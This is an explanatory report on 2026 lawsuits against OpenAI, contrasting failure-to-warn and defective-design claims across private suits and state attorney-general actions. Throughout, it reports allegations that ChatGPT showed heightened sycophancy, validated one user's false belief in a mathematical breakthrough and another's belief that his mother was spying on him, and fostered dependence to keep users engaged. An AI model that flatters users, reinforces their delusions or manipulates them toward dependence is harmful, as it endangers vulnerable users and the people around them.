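The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, brought twelve suits over ChatGPT into one coordinated proceeding and paused them until a judge was assigned. One plaintiff is Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough. In their petition for coordination, lawyers for Brooks and others allege that OpenAI failed to warn consumers of ChatGPT's risks and, separately, that the product's design was defective. They claim that features including "heightened sycophancy", a memory for intimate details and a humanlike manner made people psychologically dependent.

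Failure-to-warn and defective-design claims call for different remedies. OpenAI could answer the first by showing that it warned users adequately, but that would not settle whether it should have built a less flattering chatbot. It could also be liable for failing to warn but not for the design, for example if no safer version had been feasible at the time.

Some of the plaintiffs never used the chatbot. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman sues over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT, and the complaint lists defective design and failure to warn as separate counts. She feared that he would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI suspended his account the day before she sued, and a judge ordered that it stay blocked. Warning him would have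 done little to protect her, and he could not have consented on her behalf. A view concerned with harm supports protections like blocking the account, whatever the user wants.

In another case, a man killed his mother and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports an allegation that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. His estate is suing in federal court, where OpenAI failed to halt the case. The executor of his mother's estate has a separate suit in the coordinated proceeding.

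State governments rely more on a theory of deception. Eight attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses these suits along with several private ones. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about its products' safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. Greater candour would have partly answered the main charge, but the allegation about dependence concerns how the chatbot behaves, which a notice would not change. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states may have to consider many of the same claims.

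Four more families and individuals filed private suits in San Francisco on the same day that the eight states sued, and their lawyers expect these cases to join the coordinated proceeding. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) recounts an earlier case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, in which a judge let most of a family's claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The ruling did not establish that the claims were true. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published on 1 December 2026, describes the families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.
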